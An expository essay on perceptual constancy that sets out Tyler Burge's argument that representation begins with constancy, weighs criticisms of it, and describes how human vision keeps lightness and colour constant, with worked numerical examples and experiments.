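# Perceptual constancy as the beginning of representation: Burge's argument, its critics, and machine vision

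## Sensing, perceiving and representing: the question and its terms

Perceptual constancy is the capacity to perceive a property of a thing, such as its colour, size or shape, as the same while the sensory stimulation it causes changes. Someone who carries a white cup from sunlight into the shade of a tree still sees it as white, although far less light from it reaches the eye. Psychologists have studied how this happens since Hermann von Helmholtz's work in the 1850s and 1860s. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that constancy marks the point at which living things begin to represent the world. His *Perception* (2022) again treats perception as the most primitive type of representational mind. On this view, bacteria react to their surroundings, often very well, but do not represent anything.

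Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "represent" means, and philosophers and biologists do not all use the word in the same way.

### The cup and the light

The amount of light that reaches the eye from the cup depends on how much light falls on the cup (the illumination) and what share of that light its surface reflects (the reflectance). The product of the two is the luminance. Under the tree, the illumination drops and the luminance drops in proportion, but the reflectance stays the same because the glaze has not changed.

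Proximal stimulation is the physical input at the sense organ, here the pattern of light on the retina. A distal property is a property of a thing in the environment, here the reflectance of the glaze. More exactly, then, perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulation it causes varies.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen opens *Perceptual Constancy* with a similar case, a plain ceramic coffee cup that stands half in shadow but looks one colour throughout. He adds two telephone poles that look the same size though one is 100 metres away and the other only one, a penny that looks round from an angle, and a voice that sounds equally loud from across the room and from close by. In each case, the signal at the sense organ depends on both the thing and the circumstances in which someone perceives it. Those circumstances change constantly,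 and if perception simply followed the signal, the world would seem to change with them. Cohen also warns that not everything about the experience stays the same, since anyone can see where the shadow falls on the cup.

A causal chain runs from the cup to the brain through light, lens, retina and nerve, and each link varies with the ones before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that if a dog causes a state in someone's brain, so does the dog's projection on the retina. The difficulty is to explain what makes the state a perception of the dog and not of the projection.

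### Carrying information and being accurate

The content of a representation, such as a belief or a perception, is the way it presents the world as being. Content determines accuracy conditions (Burge calls them "veridicality conditions"), which are how the world must be for the representation to be correct. If someone sees a cup as white, the perception is accurate if the cup is white and inaccurate if it is a grey cup made to look white by a hidden spotlight.

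A perception can have accuracy conditions without being structured like a sentence. Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, compares its structure to that of a noun phrase such as "that white cup". One part picks out a particular thing and the other attributes a property to it. Some mental states have no accuracy conditions. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014) discuss how beliefs, perceptions and memories differ from pains and tickles. Beliefs, perceptions and memories are about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, while pains and tickles in themselves are neither accurate nor inaccurate.

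Carrying information requires less than representing. A state carries information about something when it varies reliably with it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, smoke about fire, and spots about measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that it cannot be false: if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles", by contrast, keeps its meaning even when it is false because Colleen is well.

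Suppose a tree adds no ring during one very bad summer. A forester who later counts the rings will get the tree's age wrong by a year. The forester has made a mistake, but it would be odd to say that the tree has made one too, since only the correlation between its rings and its age has failed.

It is hard to explain how a representation can be wrong. When a person on a dark road takes a fox for a dog, we can call this an error only if we have grounds for saying that the person's state means *dog*. It may instead mean *dog or fox in bad light*, in which case it was correct. Correlation does not decide between the two, since the state correlates with the second at least as well as with the first. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and have not agreed on a solution.

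Many philosophers appeal to function to explain how a state can be accurate or inaccurate. When a smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast, people call it a false alarm. But people made the alarm and gave it its function, so the falsity may belong to their use of it. Sensors in living things have no designer. They have functions because they contribute to the organism's survival, and philosophers disagree about whether a function of that kind is enough for accuracy conditions. Burge thinks it is not. He uses the term "sensory registration" for states that are caused by features of the environment, correlate with those features and have the function of doing so, but have no accuracy conditions of their own. On his account, the earliest stages of human vision are also registration, so the line between registering and representing falls within the human visual system as well as between species.

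### One image, many scenes

A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast images of the same size in the eye. This can be shown in a diagram where two straight lines spread from a dot representing the eye. A short upright stroke near the dot and a taller one further out, each touching both lines, fill the same angle at the eye. For small angles, the angle is roughly the object's size divided by its distance, so infinitely many combinations of size and distance give the same angle.

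In *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects*, Maltz, Stubbs and colleagues (2021) recreated this drawing in a laboratory. They showed people cubes one at a time in a dark tunnel, with no visible shadow or background. Width divided by distance was 0.064 for a cube 1.6 centimetres wide at 25 centimetres, and 0.063 for a cube 5.7 centimetres wide at 91 centimetres. With a corner turned towards the viewer, each cube spanned 4.7 degrees at its widest, so no one could have told from the angle alone which cube was there.

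The 32 participants showed with finger and thumb how large each cube looked. Some of the cubes were playing dice and some were Rubik's cubes, and each kind was made in both sizes. At every combination of size and distance, people saw the Rubik's cube as larger and further away than the die, even with both eyes open. So two objects of the same size, at the same distance and filling the same angle at the eye, looked different in size. How large an object looks therefore depends on more than the size of its image.

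Light raises the same difficulty. Suppose the sun gives 800 units of illumination and the shade 100, and the white cup reflects 80 per cent of what falls on it. Its luminance is 640 in the sun and 80 in the shade. A dark grey cup that reflects 10 per cent also has a luminance of 80 in the sun, so the eye receives light of the same intensity from it as from the white cup in the shade.

The underdetermination problem is that many different scenes could cause the same proximal stimulation. Vision scientists also speak of an inverse problem, because a scene produces a single image by physical laws, and vision has to infer the scene from an image that many scenes could have produced. George Berkeley recognised a version of the problem in the eighteenth century, according to *Perceptual distortions and deceptions*, an article on what computers can teach about perception. Computer vision faces similar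 difficulties. For Burge, overcoming underdetermination is the defining task of perception.

Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, grants that almost any textbook on vision starts from this problem, but does not accept it as it stands. Warren follows the psychologist James Gibson in holding that an animal in its own habitat has access to richer patterns of stimulation, which do specify the properties that matter to it.

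### Where representation might begin

*The Evolution of Visual Roles* (Nilsson, 2022) divides the evolution of vision into four stages, and the question can be asked of each. In the first, cells respond to the overall level of light and can track the time of day. In the second, dark pigment on one side of a cell makes it sensitive to direction, so an animal can steer towards or away from light, though it has to turn or scan to find out where the light is. In the third, the animal compares the signals from several such cells pointing in different directions. Nilsson counts this as the first true vision, a very coarse image that the animal uses to find a suitable place to live and move about in it. In the fourth, object vision, an animal separates things from their background and identifies them as prey, predator or mate. Only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish)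 have fully exploited object vision.

Living animals occupy every step in between. Where in this series does representation begin, and does it have a sharp beginning?

A gradual series can still contain a sharp division, just as ice warms steadily and then melts at a particular temperature, so the smoothness of the series does not answer the second question. Burge accepts that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light up to human vision, but he holds that perception is a distinct psychological kind, which he calls a "cut in nature". According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge means this as a claim about how things are, not just a convenient way to sort cases.

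The first question has three main answers. One puts the beginning of representation very early, wherever a state carries information and has the function of guiding what the organism does. Burge puts it at perceptual constancy. The third answer, which he attributes to P. F. Strawson, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, is that representing objects requires language or fairly advanced concepts.

Fred Dretske, who worked towards an answer of the early kind, supplied its best-known test case. Certain marine bacteria can survive only where there is no oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them away from the surface. If one is moved to the opposite hemisphere, its magnets lead it towards the surface, where the oxygen kills it. Defenders of the early answer can say that the bacterium is wrong about where the oxygen is. *Does Separating Intentionality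 From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* expresses the common doubt that, although the bacterium is clearly directed at something, it is much less clear that it represents anything. Arnellos and Moreno (2021), in *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, call the early camp "liberal" because it counts almost any sensory state that stands between a stimulus and a response as a representation.

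Burge's threshold excludes the bacterium but not everything small. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he attributes perception to dozens or hundreds of animal species, including some arthropods. Arnellos and Moreno, who largely agree with him, propose attributing it to an even simpler animal, a box jellyfish, which would mean perception begins at Nilsson's third stage. Burge is certain that constancy is sufficient for perception but only conjectures that it is necessary.

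The late answer has several versions. As Burge reads them, Strawson requires general principles for counting a body as the same one over time, and Quine requires a command of plurals, pronouns, identity and words such as "all" and "some". Davidson requires a concept of objectivity, and with it beliefs about beliefs. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Burge's attack on this tradition devastating overall but some of his readings uncharitable. For example, Quine credited animals with an innate standard of similarity, and Davidson described a kind of shared reaction to the world that comes before language, so "only with language" describes their views only roughly.

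### What hangs on the answer

People say that a bee knows the way to its hive, that a salmon recognises the smell of its home stream and that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Most would take the last as a figure of speech. Whether the other two are also figures of speech depends on where representation begins, and every answer has difficulties. Placing the beginning in very simple systems makes it hard to deny that a thermostat represents anything, while placing it much later implies that human infants, who plainly see things, do not represent any objects.

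Burge's own answer has awkward results, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes strongly in *Review of Tyler Burge*. It implies that smell, the feeling of heat and the states that guide a honeybee in fast flight along its route have little or no content. Biologists do ascribe content to those states in the bee, and Schwarz complains that Burge overrules them by stipulation while presenting his book as following the science. It is fair to demand that the threshold explain something, and Burge would agree, since he defends it as part of the best explanation of how perception works.

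Whether a creature represents anything does not by itself settle its moral standing, because one that represents nothing might still feel pain. Burge's essay *Perception: Where Mind Begins* (2014) names consciousness and representation as two marks of mind and deals with representation.

A program that captions a photograph "a white cup" produces words that are true or false, but English speakers gave those words their meaning. Philosophers call such meaning derived. For machines, the question is whether any internal states have accuracy conditions that do not depend on how people interpret them, and a correct caption cannot show that they do. On the early answer, a state in the program would need to carry information about the cup and have a suitable function. On Burge's answer, it would matter how the program's internal states respond when someone carries the cup into the shade.

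## Burge's argument that representation begins with constancy

Burge's threshold is the conclusion of an argument about science. He looks at which sensory states psychologists explain by saying when they are accurate, asks what those states have in common, and answers that they come from systems with perceptual constancies. *Origins of Objectivity* spreads the argument over 656 pages. Burge (2010), in *Origins of Perception*, gives a compact version, which began as a lecture in Lisbon in 2009 and now also exists in Portuguese, in Barcellos's *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”* (2026). Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

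1. A state represents something, in the full sense, if having accuracy conditions is part of what kind of state it is. The sign of this is that a successful science has to mention those conditions in order to explain the state.
2. Perceptual psychology is a successful science and explains perceptual states in this way. The sciences of simpler sensory capacities do not.
3. The difference arises because perceptual systems overcome underdetermination. From stimulation that many scenes could have caused, they form a state about one scene.
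4. They do this by means of perceptual constancies, and sensory systems without constancies do not do it.
5. So representation begins where perceptual constancy begins.

### What a science has to mention

Almost anything can be described as accurate or inaccurate. Someone could say that an organism's DNA represents its body more or less accurately, or that a planet's current motion represents its normal orbit. Burge mentions both examples but dismisses them. Astronomers explain an orbit by mass, velocity and gravity, and calling the planet's motion accurate adds nothing to that explanation.

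Burge thinks that the states psychologists describe as accurate or inaccurate would be representations even if no psychologist described them that way. He also thinks that mature science is the best guide to what kinds of things exist. He contrasts this realist view of science with Daniel Dennett's view that calling a state a representation is a useful stance towards it. Someone who agrees with Dennett can accept everything psychologists do and still deny that accuracy is part of the nature of a percept (the state that perception produces).

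Another gap is that a science can mention accuracy without needing the concept. Springle, in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, argues that Burge's appeal to what science cannot eliminate fails to show that perceptual states have accuracy conditions by nature, although it may support a different kind of representation. In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge discusses whether biology or neuroscience could replace psychological explanations. He grants that science is always open to reductions, but says that none so far comes close to explaining as much, or as specifically. This is a fair reply for now, but it leaves the first premise dependent on how psychology develops.

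Burge uses animals that steer by a signal as the contrast his second premise needs. If the receptors on an animal's right side register more light than those on its left, it turns right, and by doing this repeatedly it reaches the source. A biologist can explain this without appealing to accuracy. The explanation needs only the intensity of stimulation at different places on the body, a rule for comparing intensities, a correlation between intensity and the direction of the source, and the benefit of getting there. Burge gives the same kind of explanation for how bacteria, paramecia and moths steer and how crickets follow a mating call, and he classes all these cases as sensory registration.

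Path integration is a harder case. It lets an ant that has wandered from its nest along a winding route return in a nearly straight line. In one version of the mechanism, the animal's nervous system adds up the energy it uses on steps and the strain that each turn puts on its joints, and the total corresponds to a distance and direction. If the total is off, the animal goes to the wrong place. At least where the inputs only register steps and strains, Burge denies that the animal was mistaken about where home was, although it is natural to describe it that way. He argues that calculating with these inputs cannot add a spatial significance they lacked, however well the result fits the layout of the ground.

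As it stands, this argument seems to rule out representation even in human vision, which also starts with registration. Processing turns that registration into a perception of a white cup, so some kinds of processing do produce representation, and Burge has to say which. He cannot appeal to complexity, and does not try to, since he cites evidence that some colour constancy in bumblebees arises in the retina with hardly any processing.

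### From the light to the cup

Burge's answer is objectification, which he defines as the formation of a state whose content concerns something "beyond idiosyncratic, proximal, or subjective features of the individual" (quoted in Coliva, 2012, *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*). In vision, this means separating what is due to the viewer's position or the illumination from what is due to the object.

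In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr show how this could work with a rule from the psychologist Alan Gilchrist's anchoring theory, one of several competing theories of lightness. The highest luminance in view counts as white, and the shades of the other surfaces are determined by their luminance relative to it.

Suppose the white cup, which reflects 80 per cent of the light, stands in the shade on a table that reflects 20 per cent. The illumination is 100 units, so the cup has a luminance of 80 and the table 20. The cup is the brightest surface in view and looks white, while the table, at a quarter of its luminance, looks grey. Both perceptions are accurate. Now suppose a dark grey cup that reflects 10 per cent takes its place, and a hidden lamp shines on the cup alone, so that it receives 800 units. The luminances are still 80 and 20. The pattern of light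 at the eye is the same, so the rule gives the same result, and the grey cup looks white.

So the same rule explains why people usually see the cup correctly and when they will get it wrong. Ganson and colleagues stress that such a rule has to explain both. That explanation is hard to give without saying that the percept is right in one scene and wrong in the other, which is why Burge thinks accuracy belongs in the science of vision. When an animal steers by brightness, its comparison of left and right fully explains its path, even if we could call the animal mistaken for reaching the wrong lamp.

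Burge calls regularities of this kind formation principles (in earlier work, biasing principles). They favour some possible causes of the stimulation over others, so that light compatible with many scenes produces a percept of just one. He sometimes compares this to filtering. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, find the comparison useful but warn against taking it literally. An air filter receives particles of every size and lets some through, whereas a visual system registers only light and never receives the possible scenes themselves.

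Many psychologists describe the principles as assumptions from which the visual system draws inferences. Burge thinks this is a mistake, because the principles describe what happens in the system and are not the content of any state in it, even an unconscious one. One reason he gives is that they concern perceptual states and mathematical quantities, which most perceivers cannot represent. The principles describe the perceptual system as Kepler's laws describe the motion of the planets. Unlike the solar system, a perceptual system contains representations, but these are the percepts that result from the process.

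If an animal's visual system had to represent a formation principle before it could form a percept, representation would come before perception and so could not begin with it.

### What constancy adds

Burge moves quickly from overcoming underdetermination to constancy. A state that is about the cup's reflectance, rather than the light coming from it, should stay the same when only the light changes. Constancy also introduces a distinction that Burge regards as basic to all representation, between a thing and how someone represents it. A plate can look circular both from directly above and from the side, but the two percepts present the circular shape in different ways.

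Coliva quotes Burge's comparison of constancies with "Fregean informative identities". The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that people had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, because the two names present the same planet, Venus, in different ways. Perceptual constancy similarly involves identifying the same thing across different presentations, but without names or sentences.

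Ganson and colleagues deny that overcoming underdetermination always requires a constancy. Vision can recover distance from small differences between the two eyes' images, and they argue that the mechanism responsible is not a constancy mechanism. But Burge counts distance perception as a constancy, since a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away while stimulating the eye very differently.

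A percept has roughly the form of the noun phrase *this F*. A causal link between the thing and the percept helps the *this* pick the thing out, and the *F*, which Burge calls a perceptual attributive, can stand for a property, a relation or a kind. Under the hidden lamp, the percept picks out the grey cup but attributes the wrong colour to it. In a hallucination there is nothing to pick out, so the attribution fails as well. Burge thinks that someone can still perceive a thing when most of the attributions are wrong, but that at least one has to fit. If only a scatter of light particles with no connected shape causes a percept as of a body, the person is not perceiving a body.

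Perceptual attributives are few: shape, colour, motion, texture and spatial relations, among others, and perhaps food and danger. They do not include *car*, which Burge says enters human psychology through language, or, by the same reasoning, *cup*. Strictly speaking, then, vision alone represents a white, rounded body, and the viewer needs further knowledge to recognise it as a cup.

### How strong the claims are

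Burge's position is that constancies are "certainly sufficient" for perception and only conjecturally necessary, but he sometimes says outright that they are necessary. Ganson and colleagues quote him as writing "Perception requires perceptual constancies", and Adams and Maher quote him as calling constancies "necessary as well as sufficient".

Burge is more exact in *Origins of Perception*. He calls it trivial that constancy is sufficient for perception, since perceptual constancies are already perceptual capacities. He treats the claim that constancy is necessary for perception mainly as an empirical conjecture about the perceptual systems that actually exist. He also leans towards the stronger claim that a capacity without any constancy could not be perceptual in any creature, but he bases this on a judgement about when sciences need accuracy conditions, not on an analysis of the word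 "perception".

This is awkward for the argument, because saying that representation *begins* with constancy implies that there is no representation without it, which Burge only conjectures. If some animal turned out to have accurate and inaccurate sensory states but no constancies, Burge would have put the threshold for representation in the wrong place, even though everything he is certain of could still be true.

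The certain part is also less informative than it looks, because Burge defines a constancy as a capacity to *represent* something as the same. Nobody can establish that an animal has a constancy without establishing that it represents. A steady response to varying input is not enough, since every sense tolerates some variation, for instance by filtering out noise. Burge agrees that some such responses are not perceptual constancies. He declines to define the difference in other terms, but he does offer a sign of it. In perception, different variations matter for different properties (illumination for lightness, viewing angle for shape), whereas other sensory capacities tend to apply the same kinds of averaging and weighting to any input.

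Adams and Maher use "constancy" in a thinner sense, for a mechanism that gives one type of response to varying input and thereby tracks one type of distal cause. They argue that this is not enough for representation, because it differs too little from the sensory responses that Burge says represent nothing. The two sides therefore partly mean different things by the word. A researcher can test an animal or a machine for constancy in the thin sense without first deciding whether it represents anything, but the claim that constancy is sufficient for representation then needs an argument. Burge's sense makes that argument unnecessary but doesn't give the researcher a test.

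### What a percept is about, and whose it is

The disjunction problem arises even for a percept that stays the same in sun and shade, because we still have to explain why it is about *white* and not about *white or grey lit by a hidden lamp*. Burge answers with anti-individualism, the view that most representational states are the states they are partly because of relations to a world beyond the individual's mind and brain. In *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke* (2014), he lists its application to perception as the first of the four main contributions of *Origins of Objectivity*. The relations that matter for perception are mostly causal, and they can lie in the individual's own past or in the evolution of its species. Hidden lamps played little part in either, so on Burge's view the percept is about *white*.

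Burge gives Muñoz-Suárez the example of a fire engine. If two people and their ancestors have always gone into corresponding states when they met red things, Burge thinks it is impossible for one of them to see the fire engine as red and the other to see it as green. Seeing red could still feel different to each of them, since how it feels depends mainly on their brains.

Biology further narrows what perception could represent. Organisms were eating, mating and finding their way about before any of them perceived anything, and biologists explain those activities by the things the organisms dealt with, not by patterns of stimulation. Burge takes the same sorts of things to be the likely objects of perception. This counts against some kinds of candidates, such as patterns on the retina and philosophers' inventions like a collection of rabbit parts that happen to be joined together. Establishing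 what a particular perception represents also requires finding out what the animal can discriminate and whether the discrimination belongs to a constancy.

*Tyler Burge, Origins of Objectivity* (2012) agrees with most of the book but finds this part obscure. Burge allows that an animal might perceive something as prey, but he gives no example of a formation principle that yields *prey*. The reviewers suspect that zoology only gives researchers hints about which principles to look for. If they are right, an animal's way of life is evidence about what it perceives but does not help determine what it perceives.

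Biological activities also matter because the whole animal eats, mates and flees. The processes that form a percept take place inside the visual system, outside the animal's awareness and control, but Burge insists that the percept belongs to the animal. It lets the animal represent a goal, an obstacle or a threat and act accordingly. Without this condition, the argument would show only that parts of brains represent things. The philosopher John McDowell holds something close to that, namely that representations in the visual system enable a person to perceive but are not the person's perceptions.

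Ganson and colleagues report two replies. The first is that psychologists present their theories as theories of perception, not merely of what makes it possible, and Burge thinks we should accept that description. The second is that psychologists test these theories against what people say they see, which would make no sense if the states belonged only to a subsystem. The second reply applies only to perceivers who can report what they see. Bees cannot, and Burge does not require perception to be conscious. He counts people with blindsight, who respond to things they say they cannot see, as perceivers because they show constancies. In such cases, the evidence that the state belongs to the individual has to come from what the individual does.

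### Perceiving without concepts or language

Burge spends about 130 pages on philosophers who place the beginning of representation too late. He calls their view Individual Representationalism. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* quotes his definition, that an individual can represent the world objectively only if it also represents the conditions that make this possible. In an older version, which he finds in Bertrand Russell, people construct the physical world in thought out of private sense data. His main targets are Strawson, Quine, Davidson and Gareth Evans. Evans held that a state that carries information about an object becomes a perception only when it joins a framework of concepts.

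Burge makes much the same objection to all four. They find something that has to be true for perception to be possible, or a sophisticated ability that adult humans have, and conclude that the perceiver must grasp it. Strawson and Evans, for example, require the perceiver to grasp the distinction between how things seem and how they are. According to the science, bees, spiders and human infants perceive things without being able to think about that distinction. Burge concedes that the requirement is partly right. As the 2012 review explains, he thinks that a perceiver's visual system has to separate stimulation from its distal causes, and that this is a more modest version of what Strawson wanted. The visual system does this through formation principles, without the animal having to think about it.

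Whether this refutes Strawson depends on what he was trying to explain. Burge himself distinguishes what it takes to represent things in the environment from what it takes to conceive of them *as* independent of one's mind. The reviewers complain that he then judges his opponents almost entirely on the first question, though they were often interested in the second. A bee is a good counterexample to a theory about the first question but has no bearing on the second.

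Burge holds that thought begins when an individual can attribute something without applying it to a particular thing it is perceiving. The thought that every planet is a body, for example, doesn't single out any planet. Perception never attributes in this way, and it has no "not", "if" or "all". When a line does not lead to a spider's prey, Burge says that the spider perceives a gap where it had anticipated a continuous line, rather than seeing that the line is *not* a route.

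### What the 2022 book adds

In the full title, *Perception: First Form of Mind*, "form" covers the structure of percepts, how they are formed, and the form of the visual system and of the system that connects vision to movement. Burge now gives the content of percepts a formal semantics, an exact account of how their parts determine when they are accurate. He also explains how this structure fits into an iconic format, which is more like a picture or map than a sentence.

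The third chapter is titled "Perceptual Constancy: A Central Psychological Natural Kind". A natural kind is a grouping found in nature that supports explanations, such as gold. Burge already called constancy a natural kind in 2010, and his claim that representation begins with constancy depends on its being one. If the constancies form a single kind, it makes sense to ask which animals had it first. But if "constancy" is a loose name for several unrelated mechanisms, they may have appeared at different times in different senses, and there would be less reason to expect one sharp beginning.

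The new book, *Perception*, also says more about how perception relates to attention, memory, anticipation, affect, learning, imagining and conation (wanting or striving for something), and uses these relations to distinguish perceiving from thinking. In his 2014 reply to Ned Block, Burge had already described perception as one of four types of representational state that operate at the same level and occur together, even in very simple animals. On his account, representation begins with perception only in the sense that perception is the causal basis of the other three and supplies many of their attributives. An animal that had one of the other three but perceived nothing would therefore be a counterexample to his view, as would an animal that perceived without constancies.

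## How human vision keeps lightness, colour, size and shape constant

If the constancies form a single natural kind, as Burge thinks, then the ways people see lightness, colour, size and shape should be alike in more than name. They share the underdetermination problem, since each property affects the eye only in combination with something else: illumination for lightness and colour, viewing distance for size, and surface slant for shape. It is less clear that the visual system solves the problem in similar ways, because seeing lightness and colour depends heavily on comparisons within the image, while seeing size and shape depends on information about depth.

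### Lightness

Lightness is perceived reflectance, on the scale from black to white. Black paper reflects about 5 per cent of the light that falls on it and white paper about 90 per cent. In sunlight of 10,000 units, the black paper has a luminance of 500. Indoors, where the illumination might be 500 units, the white paper has a luminance of 450. The black paper outside therefore sends more light to the eye than the white paper inside, but the black paper still looks black and the white paper still looks white.

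When both papers lie side by side, their luminances are 9,000 and 500 in the sun, and 450 and 25 indoors. The ratio is 18 to 1 in both places, because the same illumination multiplies both reflectances and cancels out when one luminance is divided by the other. A visual system that responds to ratios can therefore gain information about surfaces without measuring the light that falls on them.

In 1948 the psychologist Hans Wallach showed people a disc of light inside a ring of light. How light the disc looked depended on the ratio between the two luminances and hardly at all on their absolute level, so a disc of 100 units in a ring of 200 looks about the same grey as a disc of 300 in a ring of 600. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) treats Wallach's result as the classic example of a mechanism that later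 researchers extended to colour.

Wallach's ratio compares neighbouring surfaces, whereas Edwin Land and John McCann's retinex theory of 1971 deals with surfaces that lie far apart. *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions about lighting* (Murray, 2020) summarises the theory as estimating reflectance by discounting illumination at sharp boundaries. It assumes that surface reflectance usually changes abruptly across a scene, while illumination usually changes gradually.

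Suppose a dark sheet that reflects 20 per cent of the light lies to the left of a pale sheet that reflects 80 per cent, and a lamp on the left gives 800 units of light at the far left, 400 where the sheets meet and 200 at the far right. The two outer ends have the same luminance, 160, but at the join the luminance jumps from 80 to 320. If the visual system keeps the jump and ignores the gradual fading on either side, it correctly finds that the pale sheet reflects four times as much light as the dark one. The same procedure fails at a crisp shadow, because the shadow's edge is also sharp but the surface does not change there.

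Ratios alone do not determine the actual shades of grey. A ratio of 18 to 1 fits a white paper that reflects 90 per cent of the light beside a black one that reflects 5 per cent, but it also fits a grey of 36 per cent beside a very deep black of 2 per cent. In *An anchoring theory of lightness perception* (1999), Alan Gilchrist and colleagues argued that a theory therefore needs an anchoring rule, which ties the ratios to the scale of greys. They regarded theories that split the image into reflectance and illumination as the best of the earlier ones, but objected that these had no such rule and did not account for the pattern of people's errors.

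Their rule that the highest luminance counts as white explains why the grey cup looks white under a hidden lamp. Indoors, the paper at 450 units counts as white. A paper at 25 units has one eighteenth of that luminance, so it counts as black, and a paper at 150 units has a third of it, so it counts as middle grey. The rule gives the same three shades in sunlight.

It also explains the Gelb effect. In a dark room, a spotlight of 10,000 units falls only on a piece of black paper. The paper has a luminance of 500 units, which makes it the brightest thing in view, and it looks white or pale grey. If someone holds a white paper next to it in the same beam, the white paper has a luminance of 9,000 units and the first paper at once looks black, although its own luminance has not changed. Hanover College illustrates the effect with a black cat caught in a car's headlights at night. An error about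 one surface can therefore depend on whether another surface is in view.

In another well-known illusion, a grey patch on a black background looks lighter than an identical patch on a white background. If lightness depended only on the highest luminance in the whole picture, the two patches would look the same. Anchoring theory therefore applies the highest-luminance rule twice, once to the whole picture and once to each patch with its own background, and averages the results.

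Suppose the patches have a luminance of 30, the white background 90 and the black background 5. Relative to the whole picture, the calculated reflectance of both patches is 30 per cent. Relative to its own surroundings, the patch on white is again 30 per cent, but the patch on black is the brightest thing there, so it counts as white, at 90 per cent. With illustrative weights of 0.8 for the whole picture and 0.2 for the surroundings, the combined value is 30 per cent for the patch on white and 42 per cent for the patch on black.

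This explanation is successful, but there are others. Bressan, in *The Place of White in a World of Grays*, argues that each region has two anchors, the highest luminance and the luminance of its surround. Murray derives several of the main phenomena from probabilistic assumptions about lighting and reflectance, and grants that how people compute lightness is not well understood.

Researchers have also long taken the most complex illusions, in which the same object can look black or white, as evidence that vision explicitly infers a scene's three-dimensional layout and lighting. *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, in which vision fills in surfaces from their edges and needs no such inference. This would fit Burge's view that a visual system need not represent the principles by which it forms percepts.

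### Colour

Light varies in colour as well as in intensity. The eye has three types of cone, the receptors for colour vision, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. In a simplified example, each type responds only to its own band of the spectrum, and daylight supplies 100 units in each band. A white cup that reflects 80 per cent of the light in each band produces signals of 80, 80 and 80. Under a yellowish lamp that supplies 120, 100 and 50 units, the same cup produces 96, 80 and 40. In daylight, only an orange-yellow surface would produce those signals.

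Early in the twentieth century, Johannes von Kries proposed that the visual system corrects for lighting by scaling the signals of each cone type by a separate factor. Under the lamp, it would divide the long-wave signal by 1.2, leave the medium-wave signal alone and divide the short-wave signal by 0.5, which would return all three signals to 80. With real cones the correction is only approximate, because they respond to wide, overlapping bands of wavelengths. Two fabrics can also match in a shop but differ in daylight, and no scaling of the three signals can prevent that.

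Finding the factors is harder, because the eye receives no separate signal for the lamp's colour. Researchers have concentrated on three sources of information.

One source is the change in cone signals across an edge. If the cup stands on a wooden table that reflects 60, 40 and 20 per cent in the three bands, the table's signals are 60, 40 and 20 in daylight and 72, 40 and 10 under the lamp. The cup's signals are 1.33, 2 and 4 times the table's in both lights, so these cone ratios depend only on the surfaces. Another source is the average colour of the scene. If the surfaces average to grey, any tint in the average comes from the light. In a forest, this assumption would lead the visual system to attribute the green of the leaves to the light. A third source is the brightest patch, which has the colour of the light if its surface is white.

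#### How researchers measure it

The colour constancy index measures how fully someone allows for a change in lighting when matching colours. For example, a person sees a grey object in white light and then has to find the matching object in green light. If she ignores the lighting completely, she will pick an object that sends the same light to her eye as the grey one did, which scores 0 per cent. If she allows for it completely, she will pick the object with the same reflectance, which scores 100 per cent. Other choices are scored by how far they lie along the line between those two in a standard colour space. If the 0 and 100 per cent choices are 40 units apart and hers lies 30 units along the line from the 0 per cent choice, the index is 30 divided by 40, or 75 per cent. Someone who overcorrects can score above 100 per cent.

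Constancy scores depend a good deal on what the experimenter asks. In a 1986 experiment that Cohen discusses, Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves had people adjust a patch under one light to match a patch under another. People made large changes when asked to match hue and saturation, as if the two patches had looked quite different, but very small changes when asked to make both patches look as if they came from the same piece of paper. They could apparently attend either to the colour of the surface or to something closer to the colour of the light coming from it. Scores from that period went as low as 20 per cent, while later experiments with natural scenes and a single light source have often given 80 per cent or more.

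*Color constancy mechanisms in virtual reality environments* (Gil Rodríguez, Hedjar and colleagues, 2024) tested the three sources of information separately. This is hard to do with real objects, because changing one source tends to change the others. In a virtual reality headset, the experimenters could control how every surface reflected each light. They built a virtual office and a virtual forest, and ten people took part in each.

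A participant spent half a minute with a grey lizard under neutral light. The light then switched to red, green, blue or yellow, or stayed neutral, and the participant looked around for a minute to adapt. Next, five lizards of different colours appeared around the scene, and the participant pointed to the one most like the original. One lizard had the same reflectance as the original, so choosing it would show perfect constancy. Another reflected the same light as the original had under neutral light. Two had colours between these, and the fifth had a colour beyond the reflectance match. Each participant did this 30 times for each light and each version of the scene.

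The experimenters removed the information at the edges by putting every lizard on a rose-coloured leaf that gave the same light-meter reading under every illumination. They removed the brightest patch as a clue by making the brightest object always send out neutral light, using an added sheet in the forest and the lampshades in the office. They neutralised the average colour either by adding objects tinted against the light (yellowish ones under blue light, for instance) or by tinting nearly everything already in the scene.

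| Information removed | Index in the office, before and after | Index in the forest, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Edges with the immediate surround | 96.7% to 74.1% | 84.7% to 69.8% |
| Brightest patch | 96.7% to 89.9% | 85.2% to 84.4% |
| Average colour, by adding objects | 96.8% to 76.2% | 84.0% to 74.3% |
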